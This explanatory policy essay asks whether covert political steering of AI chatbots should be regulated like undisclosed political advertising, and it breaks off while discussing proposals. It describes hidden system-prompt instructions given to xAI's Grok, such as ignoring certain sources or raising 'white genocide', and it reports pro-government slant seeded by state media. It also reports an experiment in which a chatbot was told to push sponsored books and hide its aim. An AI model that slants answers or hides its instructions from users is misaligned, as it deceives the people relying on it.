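# Should covert political steering of AI assistants be regulated like undisclosed political advertising?

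## How a chatbot can be given hidden political instructions

Covert political steering means deliberately shaping an AI assistant's answers about politics towards an aim that its users do not know about. An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok that answers questions in ordinary language. Surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on how the question is worded, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit from Princeton University.

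Many countries require by law that broadcasters and campaigns name whoever paid for a political message. A chatbot that praises a candidate because someone arranged it looks similar, and the obvious proposal is to extend the same duty to it. Whether the comparison holds depends on who gave the instruction, where it sits in the system, and whether anyone paid for it.

A developer is a company that trains a model, the large statistical program that generates a chatbot's replies. An operator is a company, campaign or other organization that uses a developer's model to offer its own chatbot, as a bank might for its help desk. A sponsor pays for or supplies a message that another party delivers.

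### Where political influence gets in

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it scraped from the web. Its initial descriptions of a tax, a party or a president come from that text. The developer chooses and filters the collection, but other people wrote it, so anyone who publishes in bulk has some influence on the model without dealing with the developer. Users see none of this, and even researchers have to infer what a commercial model's training data contained.

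The raw model then goes through post-training, in which the developer shows it examples of good answers, has people or other models grade its attempts, and adjusts it towards the higher grades. This stage determines much of how a chatbot responds, including what it declines to discuss, and the developer controls nearly all of it. The guidelines for graders can contain political instructions. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, Business Insider reviewed internal documents in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advised its data annotators to mark examples of "woke ideology". *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a small amount of ideologically biased material at this stage shifted a model's positions, with effects that carried across topics. Some developers publish a model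 specification, a document on how the model is meant to behave, but nobody can check the graders' guidelines by talking to the chatbot.

The easiest place to intervene is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language that the model receives before the user's messages. The developer writes one for its own app, and an operator writes one for whatever it builds on the developer's model. An employee can change it without retraining the model, and the change reaches every user at once. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) describes how companies add long instructions that users can't see. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its prompt, but companies can block this. In July 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, passed on a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version of xAI's chatbot, had measures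 to stop it from showing its prompt. In October 2026 researchers testing Grok noticed additional instructions, hidden from the user, in some of its requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

The remaining route is retrieval, because many assistants search the web while composing an answer, and what they find can matter more than anything in the model itself. The developer picks the search tools and can write rules about which sources to use, but outsiders write the pages. Users can usually follow links to the pages a chatbot cites, but they cannot see which pages it skipped. During Japan's February 2026 lower-house election, Miyazaki and Hall gave invented voter profiles to five models, producing 36,300 observations. All five recommended the Japanese Communist Party to profiles with left-leaning policy stances. Stanford APARC's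 *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes this result to which sources the models could reach.

Sponsored material could also enter through retrieval. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews all carry advertising. But *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed the companies' documentation as of May 2026 and found that the major systems labelled advertisements and kept them visibly separate from the answer. Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented system that auctions places inside the generated text.

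### One tax question, three answers

A hidden instruction has to do little to steer a chatbot's answer, as an invented example shows. A state is about to vote on raising its top income tax rate by two percentage points to pay for schools, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the proposal is a good idea. The chatbot finds three documents. The state budget office estimates that the increase would bring in $400 million a year. A business federation warns that employers would leave. In a university study of a similar rise in a neighbouring state, few employers left.

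Without political instructions, the chatbot gives the revenue estimate, reports both the federation's warning and the university's finding, and leaves the choice to the resident.

An operator then adds a line to the system prompt asking the chatbot to stress the costs to employers. The chatbot reads the same three documents, but its answer now opens with the federation's warning, spends two paragraphs on a family firm's tax bill, and mentions the schools only in the last sentence. Nothing in the answer is false. A careful reader may still notice the slant, and a follow-up question will bring out the rest, because the model has all three documents in its context.

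Suppose the operator's line instead tells the chatbot to ignore sources reporting that few employers leave. The chatbot then excludes the university study before it starts writing. Its answer can be even in tone and give the schools and the employers equal space, but it will still report that the evidence points to employers leaving. The links at the bottom lead to real documents. Nothing in the answer shows the resident that a source was left out, and asking for more evidence brings back the same filtered set of sources.

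Qiu and Mei offer a definition, written for commercial advertising, that pins down what changed. They measure the influence of an intervention π as

ATE(π; u, c) = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where x is the outcome that somebody wants to promote, u the user's preferences, c the context of the conversation, and do(∅) the case with no intervention. ATE stands for average treatment effect. For the tax question, let x be an answer which implies that employers will leave. If 30 answers in 100 imply it without the instruction and 75 in 100 with it, the influence is 45 percentage points. The resident receives one answer from the instructed chatbot and never sees the baseline.

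That baseline need not be neutral, so an assistant can be slanted without anyone having steered it. Slant is a measurable lean in an assistant's political answers, whether or not anyone intended it, while steering is deliberate. A model can lean left because of the text it learned from, even if nobody at the company wanted that. A developer could also covertly steer a left-leaning model without leaving any measurable slant, by secretly instructing it to favour conservative arguments until its answers tested as balanced. Researchers can measure slant by questioning a chatbot, but to establish steering they need evidence about people, such as the text of an instruction or an admission by whoever wrote it.

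### The Grok incidents

The fullest evidence of that kind concerns Grok, which xAI runs as a separate app and inside X, Musk's social network. VentureBeat reported that in February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, a user posting as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of Grok's internal instructions. One instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), this line was among Grok's search instructions, so it worked like the omission in the tax example, by removing sources before Grok wrote anything.

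*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the line and gave the company's account. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made the change without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin took the episode as proof that the system worked, since users could read the prompt. A former xAI engineer replied by asking whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review.

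Three months later, at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a theme of Musk's posts, in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a reply about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and Grok's kept making nearly identical points.

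xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification". In the statement that IT-Online reproduced, the company said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against xAI's policies, and that whoever made it had got round the existing review process. It promised stricter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and it began publishing Grok's prompts.

Nobody outside xAI can confirm that either employee acted alone. But even by the company's own account, one person could change a widely used chatbot's political answers overnight, and both times the company left it to users to notice. Users caught the February instruction because they could read Grok's prompt, and the May one because the reply it produced also appeared under questions unrelated to South Africa. Golbeck thought that whoever wrote the May instruction had made a mistake, which caused the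 reply to come up far more often than intended. If it had appeared only under questions about South Africa, users might well have taken it for Grok's ordinary opinion.

Later changes at xAI were company policy rather than the work of a rogue employee. In July 2025, xAI added lines to Grok's system prompt telling it to assume that some media information is biased. Fortune (2025) described an answer soon afterwards in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Musk was sometimes open about the aim. WUSF (2025) reported that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, which have long worried Musk.

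The New York Times tested the effect of such changes by putting the same 41 political questions to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July 2025 the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An owner who uses the system prompt to push answers in one direction can evidently move some of them in the other.

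Another Grok episode falls between slant and steering. In July 2025 Willison found that Grok 4, when asked about a controversial subject, would quietly look up Musk's posts before answering. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treated this as proof of owner control. Willison doubted that anyone had instructed Grok to do it. According to Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, the prompt Grok displayed called for sources representing all sides, and Willison suspected that the model's own reasoning had led it to Musk's opinions. If so, users were getting the owner's views even though no one had told Grok to provide them.

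### State media in the training data

Training data is the hardest route to observe. The most thorough study of it, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examines whether governments that control their own press already influence foreign chatbots through the text those chatbots learn from.

About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text used to train language models, shared long runs of wording with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents and outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other pages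 before anyone collected it.

Matching text is weak evidence of how a model behaves, so the team next trained a small open model, Llama 2 13b, on more of the scripted news. After 6,400 extra documents, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and general Chinese web text had a weaker one still. These differences count against the simpler explanation that any Chinese text would make a model's answers more favourable to China.

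Researchers cannot retrain a commercial model, so the team tested commercial models by comparing their answers across languages. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 70 political questions about China, once in Chinese and once in English. Nine research assistants then read each pair of answers, unlabelled and translated into the same language, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions unrelated to China, they chose it about 50% of the time, as expected by chance. The 75.3% figure measures only how often the answer to the Chinese prompt was judged the more favourable of the two. The answers in a pair could differ very little, and neither had to be pro-government.

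GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. With an AI model as judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. Messing, a co-author, has since rerun the core tests on current models and found that every one still gives more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. The finding also extends beyond China, as models tested across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere described the government more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. This result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations.

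The researchers also believe that the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Margaret Roberts, another co-author, said in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the study is not evidence that AI companies meant to please those governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind. The team therefore found slant rather than deliberate steering, though the finding gives governments a reason to try steering in future.

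### Six cases

"Hidden political influence" covers arrangements that a law might have to treat quite differently. Six cases span most of the range.

| Case | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Paid steering | A campaign or other sponsor pays the developer to have the assistant favour its side |
| Owner's steering | The developer's owner imposes personal political views on the assistant |
| Operator's steering | A company, campaign or other body steers a chatbot that it has built on another firm's model |
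| Government-required steering | A government makes the developer or operator shape the answers |
| Source seeding | An outside group plants web pages for chatbots to retrieve or learn from |
| Unintended slant | The answers lean although nobody meant them to |

Steering by a chatbot's owner is the best documented kind because of Grok, although xAI attributes the February and May incidents to employees. Concern about such steering crosses party lines. In an opinion column, *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) mocks Vice President JD Vance for warning that the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer while apparently exempting Musk from that criticism.

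The clearest examples of government-required steering come from China. DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings or the camps in Xinjiang, and one study found that Chinese chatbots dodged about 36% of political queries while ChatGPT dodged none, according to International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot*. A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes models that have begun to answer but reframe the subject to fit the state's position, which is much harder for a user to notice. In the United States, The New Republic has argued that the Trump administration now has the machinery to control what chatbots say, but this is a claim about power and doesn't document an actual instruction.

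Political parties already tailor their messages for AI systems, according to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*. It is less clear how often this source seeding changes a chatbot's answers. The developer may be as unaware of it as the user, so requiring developers to disclose their instructions would not cover it.

Unintended slant is common and takes many forms, including the Japanese recommendations, the state-media findings and an effect of personalisation. In the Princeton audit, switching on ChatGPT's memory of past conversations moved its election answers slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. In other cases, it is unclear whether the slant was intended. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up, asked ten commercial models for pamphlets, limericks and other political criticism, and found them more likely to refuse when the target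 was a government that restricts such speech. The Board could not determine the cause, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026). The refusals may stem from the training data, or the companies may have chosen caution after weighing their legal risks.

An operator can steer a chatbot with no more than a paragraph in its system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) treats this kind of steering as conceivable but reports no instance of it. Gab, a social network with a right-wing following, has a chatbot called Arya. The Washington Post included Arya in a test of political lean, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. A lean in Arya's answers would not by itself show what instructions Gab had given it. Steering by operators is best classed as easy to carry out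 but thinly documented.

Paid steering is still hypothetical. Qiu and Mei's review found no system that sells placement within a chatbot's answers, even for ordinary products, and no political campaign is known to have bought it. Yet paid steering would be the form most like a political advertisement, with a sponsor, a payment and a message in someone else's voice. Most of the better-documented cases of steering involve no payment.

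## What political advertising disclosure laws require

Sponsor disclosure is a legal duty to tell the audience that somebody paid for or supplied a message, and who did. American broadcasters have this duty under the Communications Act of 1934, and American election campaigns have a separate one. The European Union and the United Kingdom have newer laws on online campaigning. In each case, lawmakers had to decide what triggers the duty, who bears it, what the notice must contain, what records to keep and who enforces it. For chatbots, the trigger matters most because most of the known steering is unpaid.

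### American broadcasting

Section 317 of the Communications Act, printed in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, covers anything a station broadcasts in return for money, a service or other "valuable consideration", paid directly or indirectly. When the station airs the material, it must announce that it was paid for or furnished, and by whom. Free props and services generally don't count, unless the supplier gets a mention that goes beyond the ordinary use of the item in the programme.

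Rules for political material are stricter. Section 317 lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, require an announcement when someone gives a station free material to induce it to air a programme on politics or a controversial issue. The FCC requires this in *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements* (2021), usually known as rule 73.1212, which covers free films, recordings, scripts and services of any kind. The station must make the announcement at the start and end of the broadcast, or once if the broadcast lasts five minutes or less.

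Suppose the business federation in the earlier tax example writes a script about employers leaving the state and persuades a radio station to read it on air. The station must tell listeners that the federation supplied the script, even if no money changed hands. A free script about fly-fishing would need no announcement unless it promoted a particular brand of fishing rod.

The station is responsible for disclosure and must use "reasonable diligence" to learn from its employees, and from the people it deals with directly, whether an announcement is due. It must name the real sponsor, so if an agent books the airtime, the station must name the agent's client if it knows or could reasonably find out who that is. When an organization sponsors political or controversial material, the station must keep a list of the organization's senior officers or directors available for public inspection for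 two years. The FCC restated this requirement in 2025.

Section 507 separately covers payments that bypass the station's management. According to FCC guidance, if a record company pays a presenter to play its songs, both must disclose the payment so that the station can announce it. The FCC asks anyone who complains about a missing announcement to explain why they think somebody paid and to attach any supporting documents, but listeners seldom have evidence of the payment.

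In 1975 the FCC said these rules aimed to preserve "the audience's right to know by whom it is being persuaded". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) repeated the phrase in a 2024 submission to the FCC, *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*.

Since 2021 the FCC has also required stations to disclose when a foreign government or foreign political party has provided a programme that runs on leased airtime. The station must name both the foreign body and its country. In 2024 the FCC decided that these rules cover advertisements about political issues but not candidates' own advertisements.

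### American election campaigns

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers a second set of rules, which covers federal elections and calls the required notice a disclaimer. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, are strictest for political committees, the registered bodies that raise and spend campaign money. These committees must put a disclaimer on all their public communications, on any email they send in more than 500 similar copies, and on every website and "internet application" they offer to the general public.

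Everyone else needs a disclaimer only on public communications that expressly urge people to elect or defeat an identified candidate or that ask for political contributions, and on "electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that refer to a federal candidate shortly before an election. A ballot measure has no candidate, so an advertisement about the state's tax proposal would need no federal disclaimer unless a political committee ran it or it asked for political contributions. State law might still require one.

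The disclaimer must make clear who paid and whether a candidate authorized the message. If no candidate did, it must give the payer's full name and a street address, telephone number or website. On radio and television, candidates must also state in person that they approve their advertisements. The FEC chose not to impose that requirement online.

Whether an internet advertisement needs a disclaimer depends largely on whether it is a "public communication". Since 2006, the term had covered paid advertisements on other people's websites. The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) widened it to messages placed for a fee on another person's website, device, application or advertising platform. Readers must be able to see a written disclaimer without clicking on anything. If the full disclaimer would take up more than a quarter of the advertisement,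 the advertiser may use a shorter version that names the payer and lets readers reach the rest in one step.

The 2022 wording did not cover a campaign that posted a video for free and then paid the platform to show it to more people. The FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024) closed this gap by adding messages "promoted for a fee", which covers payments to a platform to increase a message's circulation, prominence or availability. But the FEC declined to cover paid influencers. A video needs a disclaimer if a committee pays a platform to boost it, but if the committee pays an influencer to post the same video to her own followers, the post is not a public communication. The FEC reasoned that her followers have sought out what she posts.

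Two Democratic commissioners called this a missed "golden opportunity", according to Hacking But Legal's *Paid, Hidden, and Legal*, an essay on covert sponsorship. The Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance group, petitioned the FEC in 2025 to reverse it, but the FEC lost its quorum on 1 May that year and could not act. Texas and California have passed their own disclaimer laws for influencers.

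Federal law is tougher on hidden foreign money than on hidden domestic money. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose the relationship. Prosecutors relied on it in 2024, when they accused two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT of secretly funding American commentators. Hacking But Legal argues that an American billionaire who hid the same payments in the same way would have broken no disclosure law. On that account, US disclosure rules for domestic sponsors are patchy, and those sponsors are more likely than foreign ones to pay for a slanted chatbot.

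### The European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has the widest definition of political advertising. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The definition covers preparing, promoting or disseminating a message "by any means". A message from a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a minister, or from someone acting on that actor's behalf, counts unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anybody else counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. An advertisement about the tax proposal would qualify in the EU even if no party was involved.

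The word "designed" narrows the definition considerably. The regulation's preamble calls for a clear and substantial link between the message and its potential to influence a vote. Authorities should look for that link in the message's content, sponsor, timing and audience, and they may not infer design solely from the message's actual effect. An assistant with an unintended political slant would fall outside the definition even if it swayed many voters.

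The labelling duties apply only to advertising services, meaning work that people normally do for remuneration, including benefits in kind. The definition of political advertising also mentions "in-house activities", but according to the preamble these matter only for the chapter on targeting people using their personal data. The regulation therefore doesn't require a party to label posts that its own staff write and publish, or an ordinary user to label a political view posted without payment.

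Where a service does exist, the sponsor must truthfully declare that the advertisement is political, and each firm involved must keep records for seven years of what it did, what it charged, where the money came from and who ultimately controls the sponsor. The publisher must attach a prominent label that identifies the message as a political advertisement, names the sponsor and anyone controlling it, and discloses any linked vote and any use of targeting. The label must also direct readers to a longer notice with up to 13 items of information, including the amount spent and whether the funds came from inside or outside the EU. A publisher that cannot complete the information promptly must not run the advertisement.

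Online advertisements also go into a public archive and stay there for seven years after they last appear. Most publishers have 72 hours to submit them. In the three months before a vote, the regulation bars most non-EU sponsors. National authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines.

### The United Kingdom

British law requires an "imprint", a short notice that identifies who is behind a piece of campaign material. Part 6 of the *Elections Act 2022* extended this long-standing duty from printed to electronic material from 1 November 2023. The imprint gives the name and address of the promoter, meaning the person who causes the material to be published, and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter acts. It must be part of the material or, if that isn't reasonably practicable, directly accessible from it.

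Paid political advertisements online need an imprint, whoever publishes them. Some unpaid material also needs one if it comes from the groups listed in the explanatory notes to the *Elections Act 2022*, which are registered parties, recognised third parties (campaign groups that have registered with the regulator), candidates and future candidates, elected office-holders and referendum campaigners. A British party's unpaid election post therefore needs an imprint, but the EU regulation doesn't require a label on the same post from a party elsewhere in Europe.

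The *Elections Act 2022* defines publishing as making material available to the public or any section of it, but excludes telephone calls and SMS messages. Breaking the imprint rule is a criminal offence. Courts can order people to take material down, and the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, can also issue take-down notices.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who gives the notice | What it must contain | Records | Who enforces |
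| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US broadcasting | Payment, or free material for a political or controversial programme | The station | That someone paid for or supplied the material, and who | Sponsor's officers, for two years | FCC |
| US federal campaigns | A committee's public messages, websites and apps; other people's paid messages for or against a candidate, or seeking contributions | The committee or payer | Who paid, and whether a candidate authorized it | None in the disclaimer rule | FEC |
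| EU | A paid service for a political actor, or a paid message designed to influence a vote or a law | The publisher, using the sponsor's information | That it is a political advertisement, the sponsor, any linked vote, any targeting | Seven years, plus a public archive | National authorities |
| UK | Anyone's paid political advertising; unpaid campaign material from parties, candidates and similar | The promoter | Names and addresses of the promoter and anyone behind the promoter | No public archive | Courts and Electoral Commission |

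### Why the duty follows money and campaigns, and why news is exempt

A listener who hears a presenter praise a candidate will probably assume the praise is the presenter's own view, and would trust it less if they learned the candidate had paid for it. Hiding the payment therefore misleads listeners about the presenter, even if the praise is true.

Payment is also a practical trigger because it leaves invoices, contracts and bank records, so an authority can establish a breach without ruling on whether the message was accurate or fair. Hacking But Legal, whose essay proposes a new criminal offence for the worst cases, wants investigations to start only from such evidence, because prosecutors who could start from the speech itself might target speakers they dislike.

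Basing disclosure on payment also avoids burdening ordinary people's speech. The FEC's first internet rules, *Internet Communications* (2006), contrasted media that charge substantial advertising fees with the internet, where almost anyone can afford to speak. Opponents of the later "promoted for a fee" wording still worried that it would chill citizens' speech. In the final version, the FEC made clear that this wording requires no disclaimer from speakers whose only costs are creating a message or distributing it through a forum they control.

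Lawmakers can demand more of parties and candidates, who are trying to win votes whether or not they pay for a particular post. Parties and candidates have usually registered with an authority already, and there is an identifiable person to hold responsible.

News organizations also try to influence votes when they endorse candidates or campaign for a policy, but disclosure laws mostly don't cover them. American broadcasting rules require an announcement only when an outsider pays for or supplies the coverage, so a station has nothing to announce if its owner orders the newsroom to cover a candidate favorably. American election law expressly excludes the cost of news stories, commentary and editorials from its definitions of campaign contributions and spending, unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. This exemption extends to internet and electronic publications,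 a phrase the FEC intended in 2006 to include new technology as it developed.

In the EU, Regulation 2024/900 exempts political opinions and other editorial content "subject to editorial responsibility", whatever the medium, unless a third party pays for the opinion or its publication. People speaking in a personal capacity are also exempt unless someone pays them. In the UK, a newspaper's leading article ordinarily meets neither of the triggers, because nobody paid to place it and the newspaper is not a party or a candidate.

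The preamble to the EU regulation defends the media exemption on grounds of press freedom. The media provide a space for public debate, especially before elections, and a state that could regulate their opinions as advertising would have power over that debate. The exemption also assumes that someone is accountable for the content. Readers know which newspaper they are reading, and many know its politics.

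It is unclear whether a chatbot's developer can claim a media exemption. Regulation 2024/900 does not define editorial responsibility. A company that writes its assistant's instructions and chooses its sources does some of what an editor does, but no editor reads the answers before users see them. The exemption matters most when the owner does the steering. When xAI told Grok to assume that some media information was biased, it acted much like a newspaper owner setting the paper's editorial line, which none of these laws requires an owner to disclose.

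### Laws that only identify the AI

Other laws deal with a different kind of concealment through AI-identity labels, which disclose only that the user is talking to an AI or reading AI-generated text.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, is the most far-reaching disclosure rule. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. An organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform people on matters of public interest must also disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exempts much of what a newsroom would publish.

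California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), a law firm's survey, ranks it among the more limited state laws on the subject, because it applies only when someone intends to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity and does so for a particular purpose. Those purposes include deceiving people into a commercial transaction and deceiving them to influence their vote, which makes it one of the few bot laws aimed partly at politics. But a chatbot that openly presents itself as an AI complies, whatever its operator has told it about the candidates. Maine and New Jersey have bot laws that require no proof of intent, but both concern commerce.

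In August 2024 the FCC proposed a label for political advertisements on radio and television. Broadcasters would have had to ask advertisers whether they had used AI and, if so, announce that the message "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". The proposal appears to have gone no further. Brendan Carr, who voted against it as a commissioner, became the FCC's chairman in January 2025.

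EPIC supported the idea of an announcement but objected that it would be the same for an AI-generated jingle as for a fabricated video of an opponent. EPIC wanted broadcasters to specify which part of an advertisement was artificial. It feared that campaigns could use a vague announcement to cast doubt on the genuine parts.

AI-identity labels have a more basic problem when applied to covert steering, because they don't name anyone who has arranged for the chatbot to favour a side. People who open ChatGPT or Grok already know that they are talking to a machine. All three versions of the chatbot in the tax example could carry the same label.

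### Whether any of this reaches a chatbot's answers

Article 50 applies directly to chatbots, but only requires disclosure that they are AI. The sponsor disclosure laws cover some borderline arrangements, but they were written for advertisements and posts, which are the same for every reader.

Disclosure laws apply most clearly to a campaign's own chatbot. Read literally, the eCFR text requires a disclaimer on a chatbot that a US political committee offers to the public, because the chatbot is a website or an internet application. In the UK, a party's election chatbot would probably need an imprint even if the party spent nothing on promoting it, although a court might have to decide whether a private reply to one user counts as making material available to "any section of the public". In both countries the notice would identify the party, but users would still not know if the party had told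 the chatbot to skip certain sources.

If a campaign paid a developer to make an assistant favour its side, the EU regulation would seem to apply. The campaign would be the sponsor, the developer would be providing a paid service, and the regulation's phrase "by any means" is wide enough to include generated text. The preamble already mentions sponsored search results, promotion in rankings and product placement. But compliance would be awkward because the publisher has to label each political advertisement and send it to the public archive, and a steered assistant's advertisement might be part of a private conversation that no other user sees.

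American law is harder to apply to the same deal. A political committee that buys a place in a chatbot's answers has arguably placed or promoted a message for a fee on another person's application. But the FEC treats paying for distribution differently from paying an individual to address their own audience. A developer that sold slanted answers would resemble both a platform, because it controls the medium, and an influencer, because it composes the message. The influencer exclusion concerns individuals, which counts against extending it to a company. If the sponsor were a business federation that cared about the tax and mentioned no candidate, the federal disclaimer rule would not apply. The broadcasting rule alone would cover a script that the federation supplied without payment, but it binds only broadcast stations.

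These laws cover little beyond these cases. A bank or shop that adds a political line to its help-desk chatbot is not a campaign, and nobody has paid it. When a developer's owner steers the assistant, there is no outside sponsor. Under the EU regulation, this might count as in-house activity, in which case the rules on personal data would apply but no label would be required. Official information from an EU government is exempt unless it is designed to influence a vote. The American rules on foreign governments concern airtime on broadcast stations or people acting as foreign agents. A developer that shapes its answers to satisfy its own government fits neither description easily.

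With source seeding, a notice can be present and still not reach the user. A British party that publishes web pages for chatbots to find must put an imprint on those pages if they are campaign material. The *Elections Act 2022* addresses whether the imprint would survive if somebody republished the material unaltered. But a chatbot rewrites the claim in its own words and combines it with others, leaving the imprint behind on the original page.

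## The case for extending sponsor disclosure to chatbots

People judge a message differently once they know who is behind it. If the resident in the tax example learns that a business federation supplied a radio script about employers leaving, she can guess that the script plays up the employers' costs. She may believe less of it, and she knows roughly what to look for elsewhere, such as evidence from places that have already raised the tax. This defence works even when the script is true but selective, and she loses it if the station hides the federation's role.

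A chatbot can hide a sponsor more thoroughly than a radio station can. Radio advertisements usually sound different from the programmes around them, and a rival campaign can hear them and object. A steered chatbot makes the sponsor's points in the same voice as the rest of its answer, in a private conversation that no rival will see, and can tailor them to what the user has just said about herself.

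Some voters already ask chatbots for advice on how to vote. The New Republic describes a California Democrat whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude and asked which candidates fitted his values, and Claude helped him narrow the choice to two. Before the British local elections of May 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so, according to Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (2026).

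Experiments with shopping suggest that few users notice when a chatbot has a sponsor. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search page listed those books near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one, about what chance would produce. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its aim, 14.6% noticed any bias and 40.7% picked a sponsored book, still well above the rate for the search page.

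Users may even like a chatbot that carries advertising. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes research in which advertising made a chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks, yet many users preferred its answers and found them friendlier. Political slant may be easier to notice than advertising, because someone with firm views on tax will probably spot a slant against them sooner than someone choosing a novel will spot a sponsored one. But people who ask a chatbot because they have no firm view are less likely to notice a slant.

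If hidden sponsorship makes people less guarded in this way, the duty to name the sponsor should also apply to political messages delivered by chatbots. Otherwise, a campaign that must put its name on a radio ad but not on a chatbot's answer has a reason to spend its money on the chatbot.

The most doubtful step is the assumption that a notice restores the audience's defence. When Salvi and colleagues added a "Sponsored" label and a warning, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book, and the drop was not statistically significant. Supporters of disclosure could look for a more effective notice. They could also argue, as the FCC did in 1975, that the audience has a right to know who is persuading it, whatever it then decides. That argument would hold even if experiments showed that notices don't change people's choices, but it is a weaker justification for a rule that costs a lot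 to follow.

### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed plan is in *Governing AI Persuasion*, a brief that the computational social scientist Hause Lin wrote as a policy fellow at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. It concerns the Canada Elections Act, which requires partisan and election advertisements to carry a tagline stating who authorized them. Elections Canada, which administers the Act, treats online material as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a "placement cost", meaning a charge for advertising space or for access to an audience. A party pays no such charge to put a persuasive chatbot on its own website, so the chatbot needs no tagline, though the party must still report the chatbot's cost as an election expense.

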